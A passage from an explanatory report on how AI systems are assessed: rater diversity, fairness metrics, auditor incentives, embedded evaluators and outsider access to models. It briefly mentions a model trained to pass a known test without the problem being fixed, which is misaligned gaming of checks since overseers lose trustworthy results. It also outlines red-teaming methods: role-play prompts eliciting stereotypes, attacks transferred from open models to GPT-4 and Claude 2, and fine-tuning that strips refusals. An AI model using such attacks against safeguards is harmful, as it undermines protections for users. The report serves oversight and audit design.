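*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that tested whether raters' race or gender affects the faults they find. About 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, trying to make it break a safety rule, and others rated the results. When a conversation targeted a particular race or gender, raters from that group judged that the chatbot had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other raters. For the rule on stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

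The two sets of raters also seemed to object to different things. Members of the targeted group more often noticed indirect references and stereotypes that sounded like compliments. Other raters appeared more likely to object when the chatbot let a user's offensive remark pass. Members of a group were not detectably better than others at provoking the chatbot into saying something bad about that group. On this evidence, the case for matching raters to the people at risk is stronger than the case for matching attackers to them.

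Differences between raters may not come from personal experience of the particular harm. *Just a strange pic* (2025) found that demographic groups differed in how harmful they considered AI-generated images, but each group followed a similar pattern whether or not an image depicted an aspect of its own identity.

A larger study of images shows how small the average differences can be. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters in 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to rate 1,000 images together with the prompts that produced them. A randomly chosen woman gave a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with white raters and 0.503, practically no difference, for the youngest raters compared with the oldest.

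Small average differences between groups can hide larger disagreements about particular items. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and found that, out of 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else passed. Trained safety raters and two automatic classifiers also missed many biased images that the diverse raters considered harmful. The researchers deliberately chose images that earlier raters had disagreed about, so these gaps are probably wider than they would be for ordinary output.

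The most extensive recent analysis, *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026), considers raters' culture as well as their demographics. It screened 1,062 records and found only eight datasets that reported both where raters came from and their demographics. Age, gender and ethnicity accounted on average for about 5% of the variation in how strict raters were, and the broad cultural zone they came from also accounted for about 5%. In six of the eight datasets, culture helped to predict ratings even after allowing for demographics. Most of the variation was between people in the same demographic and cultural groups.

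Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups, according to how traditional or secular their values are and how much they stress survival or self-expression. Roughly 10% of items were probably unsafe according to exactly one group, so a panel without that group would have passed them. One of these items was a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries considered it offensive, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

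The 10% figure should be read with caution because it includes any item where the one-sided verdict is more likely than not, and a group could qualify with only three raters. With a stricter threshold, the figure falls to about 3%, which would still be a lot of missed faults for a system that produces millions of answers. Saakyan and colleagues also tried using AI models to predict each group's verdicts, which would be much cheaper than recruiting people. They found the models unreliable, but tested only fairly small ones.

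Some apparent differences between groups may also disappear on inspection. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to infer the rules each demographic group followed when rating chatbot conversations. For at least some groups, the rules that looked distinctive often led to the same verdicts that other groups reached.

Detailed knowledge of a harm may help assessors find faults more than membership in a demographic category does. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people who had studied at South Korean universities outside Seoul, whose graduates are widely stereotyped as inferior. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to express this stereotype. One participant, a tutor, knew that parents in competitive neighbourhoods tended to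 want tutors from prestigious universities, and asked a chatbot to play such a parent gossiping after an interview. The participants rated 52 of their 82 attempts as successful.

An outsider might never have thought of that scenario, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that outsiders would have done worse. The study did find that participants' distress rose sharply and that they came away thinking others saw their group less favorably than they had believed before. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 participants, even though they had screened out applicants who seemed vulnerable.

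### When assessors use different standards

Assessors can also agree on all the evidence and still reach opposite verdicts, as happened when ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program courts use to predict reoffending. The reporters took the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. Among those who were not, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high risk score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased.

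Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given score meant much the same thing for both races. Both sides' figures were correct, and ProPublica's own data largely supported Northpointe's claim: of the people with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

The false-alarm rate, which ProPublica stressed, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program flags as risky. The predictive value, which Northpointe stressed, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag. Suppose a program has a predictive value of 60% and a miss rate of 40% for each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of group A reoffends and only 30% of group B does.

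| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| All people flagged (reoffenders are 60% of these) | 500 | 300 |
| People flagged who do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 17% |

An innocent member of group A is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm, although the program is equally good for both groups by the other two measures. The choice of numbers doesn't matter. If b is the share of a group that reoffends (the base rate), v the predictive value and m the miss rate, then

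false-alarm rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If v and m are the same for both groups but b differs, the false-alarm rate must also differ, unless the program never flags anyone wrongly or catches no reoffenders at all. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a closely related result at about the same time. In Broward County the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied every measure. These rates are based on new charges, so they may partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest.

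Equalizing the false-alarm rates would create a different unfairness. To lower group A's rate to 17% without changing its miss rate, the program could wrongly flag only about 86 people in that group. Its predictive value for group A would then be 78%, so a judge ought to read the same label differently depending on the defendant's group.

One careful assessor could calculate all three measures, but assessors with different loyalties make it more likely that somebody reports each one. A company has little reason to publicize the measure on which its product does badly, and a judge reading a score has different concerns from a defendant who has been wrongly labelled. A court or legislature still has to decide which measure to apply.

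### Patrols and alarms

Assessors differ in what prompts them to investigate as well as in what they look for. The American political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz drew the standard distinction in a 1984 article on how Congress supervises government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress checks a sample of an agency's work for violations on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and gets involved when they do.

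McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly preferred alarms to patrols, whereas other scholars had seen few patrols and concluded that it was neglecting its duty. A patrol spends much of its time on officials who are doing nothing wrong, and can still miss violations that hurt somebody. With alarms, other people do much of the searching.

The Washington Post's test of voter guides in every American county was a patrol, while an investigation that begins with a tip responds to an alarm. The coverage formula helps show why alarms can catch rare faults that patrols miss. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations. A patrol that samples 1,000 conversations has a 1% chance of finding one. But if the public has 100 million conversations, about 1,000 people will get the dangerous answer. Even if each has only a 1% chance of recognizing and reporting it, somebody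 almost certainly will.

The advantage reverses when the people affected cannot see the fault, because p is then close to zero for everyone who might raise the alarm. Job applicants, for example, don't know how a program ranked them. If the program marks women down slightly, a patrol could find the difference in an afternoon by submitting 1,000 pairs of applications, with each pair identical except for the applicant's sex.

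Raji and colleagues found that American public inspectors in other industries, who are short of staff, seem more likely to start from complaints or signs of risk than to inspect everyone. This approach finds little where complaints don't reach anyone. Sambasivan and colleagues describe this problem in India, where they found too few journalists, researchers and activists able to question high-stakes AI. An absence of complaints there would be weak evidence that the AI systems were working well.

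### When more assessors don't help

More assessors also produce more false reports, and the coverage formula applies to these too. If each of ten assessors has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a harmless output, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Maillart and colleagues note that bug bounty programmes can become overloaded with submissions.

Requiring a majority to agree would remove most false reports, but it would also reject many real faults. With six votes needed out of ten, the ordinary fault that each assessor has a 0.3 chance of finding would pass only about 5% of the time, and a fault that only one kind of assessor can see would never pass. It is usually better to treat each report as a lead and have someone check it. Weidinger and colleagues did something similar. When two of their raters disagreed strongly, a third person read both explanations and gave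 a separate verdict. Checking takes skilled people's time, and someone has to sort the reports first.

Some tests need expertise that few people have. Most people cannot tell whether a chatbot's advice on culturing a dangerous virus would work, so even 10,000 laypeople would add almost no chance of finding that fault. These tests may also need to be secret, because publishing the advice could help someone misuse it, and developers can train a model, even by accident, on public test questions.

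This is a good argument against using large open crowds for such tests, but a weaker one for leaving the tests to the developer's own team. A small, vetted group can still include a virologist, a physician and someone who has investigated real attacks. The important factor in the formula is whether their probabilities differ.

Advocates of diversity sometimes make a stronger claim, based on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In Hong and Page's model, problem-solvers search for the best of many possible solutions. Each uses its own method to improve on a solution until it gets stuck, and then another takes over. Under certain conditions, a group chosen at random from a large enough population will outperform a group of its best individual performers, because the best performers tend to use similar methods and get stuck in the same places. In a computer simulation with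 scores out of 100, ten random solvers averaged about 94.5 and the ten best about 92.6.

The common summary of this theorem, "diversity trumps ability", claims too much. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem is close to trivial because the result follows almost directly from the assumptions. One assumption is that someone in the population can improve on any solution short of the best one. A large enough random group will then include all the necessary people, while the "best" group is in effect copies of one person who sometimes gets stuck. Thompson objected to using the theorem as mathematical proof of anything about human groups.

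One weakness of the simulation is that it scattered good and bad solutions at random, so a method that worked well on one problem was of little use on the next. Patrick Grim and colleagues showed in 2019 that when problems have more structure, and skill carries over from one to another, groups of the best performers can outperform more diverse ones. Finding faults in AI systems surely has some of this structure, since an experienced security tester is better than a novice on most systems.

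The coverage argument requires only that some assessors have a real chance of finding faults that others would miss, so it doesn't depend on Hong and Page's theorem. The browser data support this premise well, and the rater experiments support it more modestly. However, the argument doesn't guarantee that a suitable assessor is available. Hong and Page assume that, for any obstacle, somebody in the population can get past it, but an organization that recruits all its assessors from the same few computer science departments may have nobody who would think of testing for caste bias.

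## Who chooses and pays the assessor, and who controls publication

An assessor who can find a fault may still have a reason to play it down. A company that commissions an assessment usually chooses and pays the assessor, and has some say over what is published. Each of these powers can make the company's system look better than it is.

### How a hired assessment becomes biased

The choice of assessor can bias the published result even if every assessor is honest. Suppose a company's product deserves to fail, and each of five honest assessors independently has an 80% chance of failing it. If the company can hire all five and publish only a favourable report, its chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If it had to publish the first report whatever the verdict, the chance of a pass would be 20%.

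An assessor paid by its client has a reason to be lenient, especially if it hopes for repeat business. Suppose an auditor makes $100,000 a year from a client, expects to keep that client for ten years, and is sure to lose it after a critical report. Writing that report would cost the auditor about $1 million. If the penalty for wrongly passing the client is $2 million, honesty is the better financial choice only if the chance of being caught is above 50%.

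Assessors can be biased without being consciously dishonest. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out that money and loyalties can influence what experts notice and which evidence they pursue. Their main warning comes from credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate securities the banks were selling. A bank that could not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and securities backed by risky mortgages ended up with top ratings.

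A company that controls publication can bias even an assessment that its own staff carry out well. Raji and colleagues cite Google, which dismissed members of its AI team and blocked publication of their criticism of large language models. These models later became central to Google's product plans. A company can also use the reputation of an assessor it never hired. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy under the American Civil Liberties Union's testing method. The claim did not address the lawsuits over how Clearview had collected images of people's faces.

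### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence that the rules for choosing and paying assessors affect what they report comes from pollution control. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required many polluting factories to have private auditors measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative in a two-year randomised trial.

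Factories in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. In the treatment group, the researchers changed several rules together:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a factory could not withhold payment because it disliked the findings.
- Other technicians went back to a random selection of factories to repeat the auditors' measurements.
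- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers then sent independent teams to measure pollution at factories in both groups. Auditors in the control group had reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, although the true levels were often above it. Auditors in the treatment group reported higher and more accurate readings and were much less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the law.

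Audit firms that worked in both groups reported more truthfully under the new rules, which suggests that the incentives were more of a problem than a few dishonest auditors. Factories in the treatment group also cut their pollution, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

Because the researchers changed the rules as a package, the trial cannot show how much a central fund would achieve without the repeat measurements. This matters for AI because it is harder to pay AI assessors for accuracy. A second technician can measure the same chimney and get a number to compare with the first, but two experts who examine the same model for signs of deception may disagree without either being careless. The factories also had a regulator that could punish them, and most AI developers do not have one.

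Studies of other industries suggest the same. Victor Manuel Bennett and colleagues found that in New York, where drivers choose which private garage tests their car's emissions, garages with more competitors nearby were more lenient. Drivers want their cars to pass, so garages competing for their business have a reason to be lenient. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill found that auditors of working conditions in supply-chain factories reported fewer violations when a member of the team had audited the factory before.

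That finding supports rotating auditors, but research on rotation in financial auditing is mixed, because a new auditor has fewer loyalties but also knows less about the business. A new assessor of an AI company would have the same difficulty, perhaps a greater one, since much of what it needs to know is unpublished.

### What an audit scheme has to settle

Payment is one part of a larger design. Raji and colleagues compared American audit schemes in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection, and identified five features that vary between them:

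1. How the scheme picks its targets and sets the scope of each audit.
2. How independent the auditors are, which depends on who selects and pays them and whether they rotate.
3. What privileges they have, such as access to records and protection from retaliation.
4. What professional standards they must meet.
5. What has to happen after the audit, such as publishing the report or fixing the fault.

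The Gujarat trial mostly changed the second feature. The others were already partly in place, since the law required certain factories to be audited and limited what they could emit. Raji and colleagues found that nearly all established schemes have such specific standards. American auditors of organic food, for example, check producers against a federal standard. AI auditors often have no such standard, which makes it easier for a lenient auditor to justify a pass.

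### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, under growing public and political pressure, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI offered to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. These evaluators could watch a model during training and question the staff who make decisions about it, which assessors cannot do through a public interface.

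The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, replied with a letter of conditions. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the Forum asked for evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and spaces as the company's internal assessors. It also asked that evaluators be able to reach the board, publish their results and work without fear of retaliation, and that each company admit evaluators with different perspectives and specialities. Dozens of people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

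The conditions address several of the five features, especially access and publication. But the companies still decide whom to invite, and the Forum's members hope to be among those invited. The members include METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and a research institute founded by Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on the day of the letter. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

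A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out requirements for independence, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but the team that does the evaluations may be less secure. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when they trust the technology.

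EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR's staff equipment and office space. METR took no payment from Anthropic for an assessment that ended that October, but it accepted free tokens, the units of text that companies bill for when customers use a model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR used most of the tokens to analyse data.

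Refusing payment removes the risk of losing a fee, but METR still needs the companies to give it access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger from AI agents used inside such companies. METR stated that, apart from the cases it noted in the report, none of the four had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Even so, an assessor that depends on voluntary access has a reason to avoid offending the companies that grant it.

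### The dispute over publication

Both chief executives offered freedom to publish. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks.

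The companies worried that an evaluator who had seen how one of them trains its models could take trade secrets to a rival. The negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The drawback of the second measure is that an evaluator who has seen several companies is better placed to notice that one of them is unusually careless.

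Companies want to protect details of their computing power and training methods because they are commercially valuable, but the same details help evaluators judge how quickly the companies' models may become dangerous. Anthropic adds that some details could help malicious users. Commercial value and the risk of misuse are fair reasons to withhold technical details, but a company can also use them as an excuse to withhold embarrassing information.

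Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve newer partners' reports until those partners were familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve entire reports. Its normal practice was to remove confidential details, and evaluators could say so if the cuts were large.

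METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, was an early test of such terms. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent more than eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

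METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this information could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

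METR disagreed with Anthropic even though Anthropic had the power to redact. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers can therefore learn that METR and Anthropic disagreed but cannot fully check who was right. This is a bigger problem because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it.

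Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, had warned against relying on this kind of private judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies do not yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could simply verify, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Researchers need to see the evidence to develop such methods.

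Her argument is persuasive for a young science. A trustworthy pollution reading is enough for a factory's neighbours because the measurement method is well established. But a trustworthy evaluator can still be wrong about the risk of losing control of AI, and other experts have little chance of correcting a mistake in evidence they cannot see.

### Levels of assurance

A reader also needs to know how much an assessment relies on the company's word. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. The higher the level, the less auditors rely on what the company tells them. Audits at the lower levels mainly describe a particular system, while those at the higher levels examine the whole organization, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions.

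Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for all the most capable AI. They want the leading companies to soon reach level 2, at which auditors would get more private information and rely less on company statements. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organizational reasons.

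The scale would make it harder to advertise a brief check of one model as proof that a company is safe. Greater access makes an audit more informative, but it does not make the auditor more independent. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a cooling-off period for people moving between AI companies and audit firms. They leave open how to pay for audits, and call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor.

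### Separating the payer from the assessor

Kalkar and colleagues offer a detailed alternative for independent verification organizations, private bodies approved to check AI systems against set requirements. California created an approval scheme for such bodies in September 2026 but does not require developers to use them.

Under the proposal, AI companies would pay a compulsory fee in advance into a common fund, based on how much evaluation their systems need. An administrator that neither the companies nor the evaluators control would run the fund. Evaluators would bid for each job with a plan stating the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need. The administrator would reject unqualified bidders before comparing prices, so that the cheapest bid would not win automatically.

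The company could object that an evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, but it could not choose a replacement. The fund would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable verdict or for finding more faults. It would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block. This is close to the Gujarat arrangement, but without the extra pay for accuracy.

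Parts of the design already exist in financial regulation. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an expert review of a financial firm, appoint the reviewer itself and make the firm pay. American companies pay compulsory fees to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors' work. But these companies still hire and pay their own auditors, so the proposed AI fund would go further than the American system.

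A voluntary fund gives weaker protection. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta cannot take the money back, and the trustees must agree before anyone can end a board member's contract. But when the money runs low, the board needs Meta to provide more.

Kalkar and colleagues also want to take decisions about publication away from the company. The company and the body that oversees evaluators would receive the full report, as would a regulator or court where enforcement might be needed. A business using the AI system would see the findings relevant to its use. The public would get a statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations. The evaluator could report that there was not enough evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass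 by withholding necessary information.

These rules would prevent a company from hiding a bad result, but most people would still have to trust a summary, the problem Cotra identified. A compulsory fund also needs legislation, and most of the bodies it relies on do not exist. The fund's designers have a stake in the proposal because they work for organizations that evaluate AI and could receive money from such a fund.

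Changing who pays would do less to address personal ties. Kalkar and colleagues cite research from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American policy group, which found that many evaluators share social circles and ideas about AI risk with employees of the companies they assess. An evaluator who hopes to work at one of these companies has a reason to be agreeable even if a neutral fund pays for the assessment. A cooling-off period before taking such a job would help with that, but it would not change the ideas evaluators share with company employees.

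### Assessors without a contract

Journalists, academics and advocates usually assess a company's AI systems without a contract, so the company cannot choose them or edit their reports, though it may threaten to sue. They still need someone to fund their work.

ProPublica relies mainly on donations, while commercial newspapers depend on subscribers, advertisers and owners. The Washington Post had agreed to let ChatGPT show summaries of its articles, and its owner, Jeff Bezos, founded Amazon, a major investor in Claude's developer, Anthropic. The newspaper still reported serious errors by both ChatGPT and Claude in its test of voter guides. One critical article doesn't prove that such ties never affect coverage, particularly since readers don't see the investigations that editors turn down.

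Academics have salaries and public grants, but some also rely on technology companies for research funding, computing power or data. The Health Effects Institute, which funds research on air pollution, offers a possible model for reducing this dependence. It receives money from both the American government and the motor industry, but one committee oversees the research and another reviews it, both independently of the sponsors.

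Advocacy groups depend on members, foundations and other donors for money. A foundation that funds work on elections will get studies of elections, while a fault in warehouse software may go unexamined because nobody has funded a study of it. Donors seldom need a particular chatbot to pass a test, so they have less reason than its developer to want a lenient assessment.

External assessors, whom the company does not hire, may have a reason to want a harsh result. An advocacy group can raise money more easily with an alarming result, a newspaper gets few readers for an article saying that a product works, and academic journals tend to prefer striking findings. External assessors are therefore more likely to exaggerate a fault, while hired assessors are more likely to overlook one. External assessors can reduce suspicion of exaggeration by publishing their questions, data and scoring rules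 so that others, including the company, can repeat the test. Hired assessors often cannot publish this material because it belongs to their client.

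## How outsiders get access to evidence

External assessors have to find their own evidence. Someone who has only used a chatbot can show that it once gave a dangerous answer, but showing how often it does so, or why, takes deeper access, which usually requires the company's permission or a legal right.

### Watching from outside

Anyone who uses a product can come across a fault. In 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was twenty times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns. Other people posted similar stories. New York's financial regulator then examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no unlawful discrimination. The complaints were a good reason to investigate, but they could not show whether there was discrimination, because couples with equal limits had no reason to complain.

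An assessor who asks a chatbot planned questions many times can estimate how often it gives bad answers, which a few anecdotes can't show. Suppose the assessor asks n questions and gets no bad answers. If the true rate of bad answers is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 questions with no bad answers, the assessor can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3%. That could still mean many bad answers on a popular chatbot, and the estimate holds only for questions like the ones in the test.

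Assessors create simulated accounts, often called sock puppets, to see what a platform shows to a certain kind of person. They control everything about these accounts, so they can change one characteristic and see how the results change. But a simulated account has no friends or years of browsing history, so the platform may treat it differently from a real user's account.

Scraping means using software to copy web pages automatically. It can show what a site displayed and when, including posts later deleted, but not who saw them. It is less useful for studying chatbots. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that the best-known AI models require an account and that the public cannot see their answers to other people, so developers have more control over who studies their systems than social media companies do.

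### Users' data, public records and leaks

Volunteers can donate data by installing a browser extension that records what a platform shows them, or by downloading their own history and sharing it. This shows an assessor what real people saw, but people who agree to install a researcher's software are unlikely to be typical. A donated feed may also contain posts by friends who never agreed to take part.

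Public-records laws let anyone ask a government agency for contracts, manuals and test results, which can show which AI system the agency bought and what it knew about the system's faults. These laws seldom apply directly to private companies, and agencies can often withhold a supplier's trade secrets.

Leaks can reveal information that a company would not release. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal documents that included research on how Instagram affected teenage girls' feelings about their bodies. The documents showed that the company had studied the problem. They were weaker evidence that Instagram caused harm, because some of the research used small groups and asked girls what they thought the cause was. A leaker also chooses what to copy, so outsiders cannot tell what the remaining files would add.

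Some documents are now public by law. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the reports legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand, and describe a searchable library that their publication built to help readers. The reports are good evidence of what a company has told its regulator, and an assessor can compare that with what the platform does.

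### Research interfaces

A research interface lets an approved researcher's software request data directly from a company. Such access has become harder to get. X, formerly Twitter, withdrew its free interface for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

The remaining interfaces leave a lot out. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes a test in which researchers ran simulated accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. They recorded everything the platforms sent to those accounts, then requested the same posts through the official research interfaces.

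Meta's interface covered only accounts with enough followers, and this rule alone excluded 49% of the Instagram posts. Within weeks, 18% to 23% of the TikTok posts had become inaccessible, often because they had broken the platform's rules. The rate was about twice as high for political content. Some of the lost posts had millions of views. TikTok's interface also supplied only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that a web browser received, and omitted most of the signals about how TikTok had labelled or demoted a post.

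A study that relies on such an interface can still compare how large accounts discuss a subject, but it will probably underestimate how much banned material people saw, because the posts moderators removed are the most likely to be missing. Researchers could measure this gap only by scraping, which is a strong reason to let them collect data independently even where an official interface exists.

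### Looking inside the model

AI developers can offer several levels of access to a model. The table follows *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024).

| Level | What the assessor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's outputs for any input | Standard tests, hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Faster searches for inputs that cause failures |
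| De facto white-box | Freedom to run any analysis on the company's servers without copying the parameters | Nearly everything that white-box access allows |
| White-box | The parameters, the model's internal activity and the ability to retrain it | Stronger attacks, study of internal workings, searches for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, design documents, internal test results | Tracing faults to the developer's decisions, choosing better tests |

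Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can prove that a fault exists but not that there are none, because nobody can try every input. Such tests also examine the product as a whole, so when a chatbot refuses a request, the tester cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it. The model might be unsafe without that filter. A developer who knows the test can also train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying problem.

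With the parameters, an assessor can calculate how a small change to an input would alter the output, and use this to search for failures instead of guessing. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using a model whose parameters were public, and then found that the attacks also worked on the closed models. This suggests that outsiders can sometimes do without white-box access to the model they are testing if a similar open model exists.

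White-box access also allows fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Developers train models not to help with crimes, but the models may still contain the knowledge needed, and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can make them help again. An assessor who does this learns what a thief could do with a stolen copy. Fine-tuning takes computing power that many outsiders lack.

Assessors with access to a model's internal activity can also check what information it represents. Suppose an assessor worries that a chatbot changes its political answers to please conservative or liberal users. Black-box tests could compare thousands of answers and still miss a case. Showing that nothing in the model's internal activity distinguishes the two kinds of user would be better evidence that it treats them alike. But the tools for reading internal activity are imperfect, as Casper and colleagues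 acknowledge, and a poor tool would find no difference even if one existed.

Documents can reveal shortcuts that are hard to spot in a model's outputs, such as a developer asking people from only one country to rate the model's answers. Internal test results let an assessor focus on what the company has not checked. Evaluators embedded in the company come closest to having all of this evidence.

When Google lobbied over the EU's AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs, known as black-box testing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. It is too strong, but source code alone reveals little about what a trained model has learned, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for black-box testing. It argues that black-box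 access is the minimum for an informative audit because it gives concrete evidence of how the system behaves. An assessor given only documents would have to rely on the company's description. Black-box access also carries less risk of leaks, and the same test can work on very different models. Neither paper treats black-box access as enough for every purpose.

### One question by three routes

Suppose women complain that a social media feed shows them fewer adverts for well-paid jobs. An assessor could start with 100 pairs of simulated accounts, where the two accounts in each pair differ only in stated sex. The feed shows the men's accounts 30 such adverts per 1,000 posts and the women's accounts 24. To rule out chance, the assessor also runs pairs with the same stated sex and finds much smaller differences. The stated sex must therefore be affecting the feed, at least for new accounts that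 behave like these.

The assessor then asks 2,000 volunteers to donate their feeds. Men see 30 adverts per 1,000 posts, as before, but women see 15. The gap is more than twice as large among real users, but its cause is less clear. The feed may be responding to sex, to what men and women click on, or to advertisers' instructions about whom to reach. The volunteers may also differ from typical users.

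With access to the ranking system and its records, the assessor could rebuild real users' feeds with only the recorded sex changed. If that reduced the difference from 15 adverts to 9, the assessor could look for the cause of the rest by changing the click histories and then the advertisers' settings. It might turn out that deleting the sex field would do little good because the system can infer a user's sex from other behaviour. Internal documents could show whether staff knew. Of the three routes, only this one would show what the company needs to fix, but outsiders cannot use it unless the company agrees or a law compels it to.

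### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

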